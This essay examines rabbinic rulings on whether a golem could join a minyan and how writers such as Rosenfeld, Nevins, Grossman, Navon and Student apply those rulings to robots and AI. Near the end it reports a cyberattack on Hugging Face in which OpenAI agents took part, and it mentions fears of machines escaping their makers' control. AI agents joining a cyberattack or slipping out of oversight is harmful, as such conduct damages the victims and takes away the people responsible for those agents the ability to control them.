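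A cheresh is exempt from the commandments because the Sages assumed that he could not understand them. Tzadok's artificial man might understand them perfectly well. He is exempt because he has no share in the world to come, so no test of his intelligence could change the result.

### Did the Chacham Tzvi think a golem was obligated?

In the twentieth century, Rabbi Betzalel Stern drew the opposite conclusion about obligation from the Chacham Tzvi's responsum. In *Be-Tzel ha-Chokhmah* (6:99), as Spitz summarises it, Stern argues that nobody would consider counting someone who is not obligated in the commandments. He infers that the Chacham Tzvi must have thought a golem is obligated, because he considered counting one, even though the final ruling is that it does not count.

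Rabbi David Sperber, in *Afraksta de-Anya* (4:388), explained the Chacham Tzvi's doubt differently, and Spitz cites *Matteh Reuven* for the same view. In their view, the creature's status might be somewhat higher than a non-Jew's because a righteous person made it, and the Chacham Tzvi was asking whether that would be enough for a minyan. He could ask this without assuming that the creature had to keep the commandments.

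The wording of the responsum favours Stern on one point. In Sefaria's text (*Chakham Tzvi.93*), the argument for counting the creature would place it within "the children of Israel", which sounds like full membership rather than a rank slightly above a non-Jew. If the creature is an Israelite, the commandments given to Israel would naturally seem to bind it.

But this would follow only if the argument for inclusion succeeded. The Chacham Tzvi raised that argument as one side of a question and then ruled the other way. Stern presents a consequence of the rejected argument as the Chacham Tzvi's own belief.

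His general premise is also doubtful. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi was willing to let a baby in its cradle complete a group of ten, though a baby has no obligations. The baby will have them one day, which may be why anyone thought of counting it. Still, the Talmud considered counting a person who was not yet obligated, so the Chacham Tzvi could have done the same. Sperber is more convincing about what the doubt proves, even if his account of the creature's in-between status fits the text less well.

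### Being made as the deciding fact

Rabbi Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Chazon Ish after his main work, considered the golem's legal status in general. In his comments on Yoreh De'ah (116:1), he writes that something created through Sefer Yetzirah would seem to lack every right that a Jew has, and "likely" (in Grossman's translation) every human right too. Its exclusion from a minyan follows easily from its lack of a Jew's rights.

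Spitz says the Chazon Ish thought a golem would "undeniably" not count, but the original is less firm. The Chazon Ish wrote "it would seem" about the rights of a Jew, and added a further "likely" about the rights of a human being. His statement also covers anything made through Sefer Yetzirah, without the exception Leiner would have made for a creature that speaks or thinks.

Other authorities applied similar reasoning to food. Genesis says that Abraham served his visitors curds and milk with a calf, although a tradition holds that he kept the whole Torah, including its ban on cooking meat with milk. Rabbi Meir Leibush Wisser, the nineteenth-century commentator known as the Malbim, answered that Abraham had made the calf using Sefer Yetzirah, so its flesh was not legally meat. Rabbi Shlomo HaKohen of Vilna cited this as practical law and thought that such an animal's milk was likewise not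 legally milk. Tzadok held that an artificial animal could not be a sacrifice, because Leviticus 22:27 speaks of an ox, sheep or goat that "is born".

These rulings do not depend on the animal's quality. The calf was good enough for Abraham to serve to his guests, and even a better one would not legally have been meat. An artificial man judged in the same way could not improve his legal standing by talking or reasoning well.

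Rabbi Joseph Engel, a Polish Talmudist who died in 1920, also started from the creature's origin, but Spitz names him among those who defended the reasoning for counting a golem. His note in *Gilyonei ha-Shas* is on Sanhedrin 19b, the page about raising an orphan on which the Chacham Tzvi had relied. On that argument, the maker's role brings the creature into the Jewish people, whereas the Chazon Ish excluded it because somebody had made it.

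### What the manuals kept

The main opinions can be set side by side:

| Authority | Test | Result for a minyan |
|---|---|---|
| *Likutei Chaver ben Chaim* | Thirteen years since creation | Could count once old enough |
| Klein | Understanding that grows with age | Excluded |
| Assad | Presence of a soul, compared with a sleeper's | Excluded if a sleeper is excluded |
| Leiner | Full sentience, with the capacity for speech | Rava's man excluded; a perfect man included |
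| Tzadok | Obligation in the commandments | Excluded, even if intelligent |
| Chazon Ish | Creation through Sefer Yetzirah | Excluded |
| Engel | Being the handiwork of the righteous | Defends the case for inclusion |

Most people who look up a question about prayer use a manual rather than these works, and two of the best-known manuals differ on the golem. According to Spitz, Rabbi Yisrael Meir Kagan's *Mishnah Berurah* (55:4) leaves in doubt whether a golem counts toward a minyan, while Rabbi Yaakov Chaim Sofer's *Kaf ha-Chaim* (55:12) excludes it.

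Spitz thinks Kagan did not know about the Chacham Tzvi's later note. But Kagan did not need the note to find a ruling, because responsum 93 already ends with one. The *Kaf ha-Chaim* agrees with the rulings of both the Chacham Tzvi and the Chida.

In practice, a congregation would probably do the same thing under either manual. The usual rule is to omit a blessing when in doubt about whether to say it, so nine men with a golem would have good reason to leave out the prayers that need ten. The difference matters more to someone who cites the manuals as evidence of what a golem is. A reader of the *Mishnah Berurah* could easily conclude that the Chacham Tzvi never made up his mind.

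## Robots and AI systems: who cites the Chida, and for what

Azriel Rosenfeld, an ordained rabbi and professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, applied the golem rulings to computers in *Religion and the Robot*, a 1966 essay in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*. By a "robot" he meant a computer that could pass Turing's test by conversing over teletype without the questioner being able to tell it was a machine. He expected such a machine to demand civil rights, and he asked what would happen if it wanted to convert to Judaism.

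### Rosenfeld's intelligent golem

Rosenfeld asked what makes someone human in Jewish law, and he considered human parents, human form and intelligence. Human form is not necessary, because Rabbi Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague (1754–1826) ruled that killing a severely deformed newborn would be murder. Intelligence is not necessary either, at least for people with human parents. Rabbi Yaakov Hagiz questioned in the seventeenth century whether someone who killed a cheresh was culpable, but the Mishnah Berurah rejected his doubt. Human parents are therefore enough. Rosenfeld turned to the golem to find out whether they are also necessary.

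Rosenfeld noticed that the Chacham Tzvi did not settle whether a golem counts for a minyan by pointing out that it had no parents. He then listed later authorities, citing the Chida in three ways: for his own opinion, for Katz's letter in *Birkei Yosef*, and for the words of a Rabbi Yosef, a rabbinical judge in Amsterdam, quoted in *Machazik Berakhah*. According to Rosenfeld, none of these rabbis excluded the golem for lack of human parents, and nearly all of them mentioned its lack of intelligence. He inferred that an intelligent golem might well have counted as human.

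Rosenfeld's list of authorities is weaker than it looks. It counts *Mar'it Ayin* separately from Azulai, although Azulai, the Chida, wrote it. Katz's proof from Rabbi Eliezer's slave has nothing to do with intelligence. Rosenfeld also says that all of these authorities thought the golem was not legally human, whereas the Chida argued that it would not count toward a minyan even if it were. This mistake obscures a point in Rosenfeld's favour. If the Chida had thought that a man without parents could not be human, he would have had little reason to ask whether the golem was deaf. But he may have treated the golem as human only for the sake of argument, so his silence about parents proves little.

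The Amsterdam judge's view is a problem for Rosenfeld, because he said that wise men can create "life force, but not intelligence", which would make an intelligent golem impossible. Rosenfeld answered with the *Yad Ramah*, a medieval commentary, which says only that Rava had no help from above in giving his man speech. Rosenfeld thought it best to wait and see what artificial intelligence research would achieve.

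### The Conservative responsum of 2019

Rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) as a responsum for the Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, which approved it by eighteen votes to none, with no abstentions. Most of it concerns Sabbath labour, self-driving cars and weapons, but Nevins also asks whether a robot could perform a commandment, and whether it could be treated as a person or as a Jew.

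In his discussion of the golem, Nevins prints the responsa of the Chacham Tzvi and Emden in Hebrew but does not mention the Chida. He did not need the Chida for the comparison with a cheresh, because Emden had already made it. But a reader who knows only Emden will miss that the Chida went further and supposed the creature was human.

Nevins defends using mystical stories in a modern ruling. He says that some of the greatest legal authorities discussed them and that kabbalah has long influenced Jewish practice. He concludes from the stories that looking human did not give the golem equal standing. It was not born, and it lacked speech and creative ability, so it could be useful but could not sanctify God.

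Nevins grants that machines may learn to talk, so he does not rest his ruling on speech. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks engineers could build a computer that reports its own awareness much as people do, but Nevins replies that such reports would not make it a person. He finds it "reductive" to define a person as someone born to a person, though he sees that definition in the Chacham Tzvi's reading of Genesis. He also considers defining a person by responsibility and reciprocity. Some people are incapable of these, but they belong to a class of beings who are capable of them, and machines do not.

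Nevins concludes that fulfilling a commandment requires distinctively human capacities such as compassion, gratitude, wonder and reverence. A robot may bring a prayer book or tefillin to someone who cannot move, but a person must perform the ritual. In his formal ruling, he says artificial agents "do not become humans, much less *b'nei brit*" (members of the covenant).

This is a high standard, and no congregation checks whether its tenth man feels wonder. Nevins can reply that the man belongs to a class of beings who feel it, but then the man counts because he is human, whatever he feels. Nevins also writes that machines "currently" have no sense of self or obligation. That could change, but he sets no time limit on his ruling.

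When he returns to the golem near the end, he credits Emden with asking whether it counts for a minyan and with excluding it partly because it had not formed inside a human. Both the question and that reason came from the Chacham Tzvi.

### Grossman's article and Navon's chapter

Grossman, who has served as a rabbinical court judge, wrote an article for the Orthodox journal *Ḥakirah*, not a responsum. He collects the opinions on whether a golem could join a minyan but does not rule on whether an AI system could. He names the Chida once in the main text, for the suggestion that Rabbi Zeira destroyed the creature because it was dangerous. He credits the cheresh argument to "some authorities" and identifies his source, the Chida's *Birkei Yosef*, only in a footnote.

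Grossman raises the danger explanation when he asks whether people should make artificial intelligence at all, and he discusses it alongside modern fears of machines that escape their makers' control. He notes that Tzadok had the same worry and concluded that people should make such a creature only for a particular need and destroy it immediately afterwards. Grossman also quotes Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli ethicist, who permits research unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm it will cause. Cherlow doubts that the issue will become pressing, since he thinks nobody will ever create an intelligence indistinguishable from a human one.

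Grossman sorts the authorities into four positions on the golem's status, from Cordovero's denial that people can make anything with a human soul to the Chacham Tzvi's suggestion that Rava's man might be a Jew. Tzadok and Leiner hold positions between these two. The Chida's cheresh argument fits none of the four, because it does not commit him to any view of what the creature was.

The choice between them also matters outside the synagogue. In Jewish law an owner pays for damage done by his ox but not for damage done by his slave, because the slave has a mind of his own and could burn a neighbour's grain to spite his master. Grossman suggests that the same reasoning might excuse the owner of an intelligent machine. He also raises the objection that if nobody has to pay for the damage, there is no incentive to make the machine safe.

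Mois Navon's *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy* (2025) quotes the Chida in the main text, but for a different claim. Navon, a research fellow at Bar-Ilan University, argues that Jewish thought defines a person by the human soul, which he equates with human-level consciousness. He cites the Chida's comment that the potential for intelligence and speech "is from God alone", since God breathed life into Adam.

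That comment is about who can give a creature a mind, and it is much closer to Cordovero's view than to the argument about the cheresh. It does not rule out a thinking machine, because God might give a mind to something people had built. Navon reports that Rabbi Meir Abulafia, a medieval Spanish authority, thought God would grant a soul to a golem whose maker was perfectly righteous. Alan Turing gave his religious critics a similar answer in 1950.

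Rabbi Gil Student, who edits the website Torah Musings, has discussed the golem in two essays on AI: *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (Jewish Link, 2025) and *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (June 2026). He does not name the Chida in either.

| Work | Kind | Is the Chida named? | What the author takes from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld, 1966 | Essay | Yes, in the text | Support for the view that the golem lacked intelligence |
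| Nevins, 2019 | Formal responsum | Not in the golem discussion | Nothing |
| Grossman, 2024 | Journal article | Once in the text, otherwise in footnotes | The danger explanation and the cheresh argument |
| Navon, 2025 | Book chapter | Yes, in the text | The claim that intelligence and speech come from God |
| Jewish Link, 2025 | Essay | No | Nothing |
| Student, 2026 | Essay | No | Nothing |

Among these writers, only Grossman sets out the Chida's argument about the minyan, and he attributes it to the Chida only in a footnote. Rabbis also answer questions about AI that do not depend on its status. For example, in *AI for Halacha*, Rabbi Daniel Mann (2026) replies to someone who asks how far to rely on AI models for practical halakhic guidance.

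### A machine that answers Rabbi Zeira

Suppose nine men are waiting to say Kaddish, and somebody brings in a robot that runs a current AI system. It can hear and sensibly answer whatever Rabbi Zeira might have asked, and it can discuss a page of Talmud with the men.

On its face, the Chida's argument does not exclude this robot, because he relied on the rule about a person who neither hears nor speaks, and the robot does both. *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem*, by an AI practitioner in Evolve, contrasts ChatGPT with the golem of the Prague legend, which could think, plan and act but could not speak.

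The argument could instead rest on the reason for the rule, the presumption that a cheresh does not understand. A shoteh may talk and still does not count, so perhaps the law should also exclude a robot that produces sentences without understanding them. But the Chida's evidence about Rava's man was his silence. The robot's conversation suggests that it does understand, so anyone who makes this argument needs other evidence that it does not.

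In *Człowiek a technologia w ujęciu wybranych współczesnych myślicieli żydowskich*, an article on two contemporary Jewish thinkers, Klimowicz (2025) observes that speech can no longer be the only mark of humanity when people talk to machines every day. One of the two, the ethicist Danny Schiff, looks instead to the creative use of language, as when Adam named the animals without instructions. A congregation would have difficulty applying this test when counting a minyan, and some men who already count toward one might fail it.

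The age rule in *Likutei Chaver ben Chaim* would exclude the robot from a minyan for now, since no current system is thirteen years old. Writers on AI rely on other tests.

One argument against treating a robot as human is that nobody gave birth to it. Jewish Journal quotes Levine's summary of the Chacham Tzvi's responsum 93, that an artificial life form is not a human life "unless and until it issues from a human womb". This summary is too broad, because the Chacham Tzvi made the point only about murder. Navon treats the birth test as an anomaly and cites two rabbis against it. Asher Weiss, writing about synthetic meat, holds that how a thing was made does not affect its status. J. David Bleich conjectures that the authorities who insisted on birth were thinking only of creatures without reason.

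These writers no longer accept talk as proof of a soul, so a robot's conversation does not prove that it has one. Rabbi Sholom Dovber of Lubavitch, a Hasidic leader who died in 1920, had already distinguished the sounds of speech from the power of speech, which he thought was rooted in the soul. This distinction accounts for parrots and would account for chatbots too, but it gives no way to tell whether a creature that talks has the power or only makes the sounds. Navon suggests that Rabbi Zeira either could detect the power supernaturally or already knew that his friends had made the man.

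Navon thinks that today's machines lack human-level consciousness. For a future machine that might have it, he applies the rule that a doubt about a biblical commandment calls for strictness, so people would have to treat the machine as a person. They could not destroy it, for example, because that might be murder. In a synagogue, however, the same caution would keep people from saying Kaddish with the machine as the tenth man, because it may not be a person.

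**Free will.** Nevins says that a smart appliance is not free to refuse a task. But free will may not be a separate test from intelligence. Grossman cites the medieval philosopher Gersonides, who held that any intelligent being must also have free choice. On that view, a machine that really reasoned would have free will, though Grossman is unsure whether it would have human passions.

**Obligation.** This test suits a minyan better than the others, which ask whether the robot is a person. A non-Jewish visitor is a person who hears, speaks, reasons and makes choices, but he does not count toward the ten. Tzadok excluded even an intelligent artificial man because the commandments do not address him, and Nevins reserves ritual acts for people who have a sacred obligation to perform them. To pass this test, the robot would have to become a member of Israel. Rosenfeld asked whether a robot could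 convert but never answered.

### Objections to the comparison

Rava is supposed to have made his man with holy letters, which programmers do not use. For people who believe in golems, this is a serious difference, because the letters would give a golem some spiritual force that a computer lacks. Rosenfeld replied that the commentators disagreed about Rava's method. Some suggested magic or natural means, so he saw little reason to give each kind of golem a different legal status. Grossman adds that Menachem Meiri, a thirteenth-century scholar from Provence, thought people might produce living creatures through natural science and that this would not be sorcery.

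These replies make the comparison more reasonable, but they do not support counting a robot in a minyan. The Chacham Tzvi's only argument for counting the golem was that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, which would be hard to apply to a software company's product. The objection does not affect the Chida's argument, which depends on what the golem could do, not on how it was made.

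Another difficulty is that software has no body. Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* starts from Bleich's list of authorities' views of the golem as a Jew, a non-Jewish person, an animal or an inanimate object. In the essay's view, a chatbot cannot be either kind of person because there is no precedent for a human being who exists only through a digital interface. It is not like an animal because it does not move and has no biological life. The essay classes it as an inanimate object, for lack of a better model.

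This is convincing for a chatbot but less so for a robot, which has a body and can walk into a synagogue. Rosenfeld's example of a deformed newborn also shows that human shape is not essential, though only for a child of human parents. A more practical problem is that the Shulchan Aruch requires the ten in a minyan to be in one place, and it is hard to say where a program is if it runs in several data centres.

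Mosaic's *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024) calls the golem's usefulness as a stand-in for AI debatable, and counts at least a dozen journal articles on Judaism and AI, not including discussions of the golem. *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* still uses the golem but prefers the legends to the legal models, because the legends suggest welcoming a technology while limiting it.

Student begins his 2025 essay with a similar complaint, that Jewish discussion of AI starts with the halakhic status of a golem and often goes no further. He calls the Chacham Tzvi's reasoning "hardly rigorous" and objects that it relies on stories nobody has to take literally.

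Student then defends the discussion as a way to think about beings that fit no legal category. If nothing in the law covers such beings, people might conclude that they may lie to them, steal from them or kill them. He points out that Rabbi Isaiah Horowitz's defence of Joseph's brothers, if generalised, would imply that a man may assault a lifelike female robot. He doubts this, and tentatively suggests that basic rules of civil order, such as the bans on murder and theft, might bind both people and artificial beings. That would give a machine some protection without making it a Jew.

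A year later, Student (2026) took a much firmer position in *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, calling AI a tool and the question of whether it thinks a distraction. In the version that Jewish Vues printed, he writes that "capability is not humanity", and defines a human being by birth, a soul and a sacred responsibility before God. He worries that technology may overtake any definition based on a function such as speech. This worry is sensible, because the talking robot would meet a definition based on speech.

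But Student also claims the authorities agree that a golem's status depends on who made it, not on what it does. The Chida is a clear exception, since he argued from what Rava's man could not do. Emden argued the same way, and Leiner would have counted a fully sentient golem.

In *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence* (November 2026), Rabbi Max Hollander objects that the Jewish conversations he has seen are mostly about what makes us human or how communities can use AI, and neglect the work of keeping people safe from it. He mentions a July cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face in which 1,200 OpenAI agents took part.

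Hollander is right that nobody needs to settle the minyan question before regulating AI. Some writers on golems did consider danger, though, including the Chida, who guessed that Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's man out of fear. The Chida did not say what the maker of such a creature should do, but Tzadok gave a rule. Applied to AI agents, it would mean starting one only for a particular job and shutting it down as soon as the job was finished.
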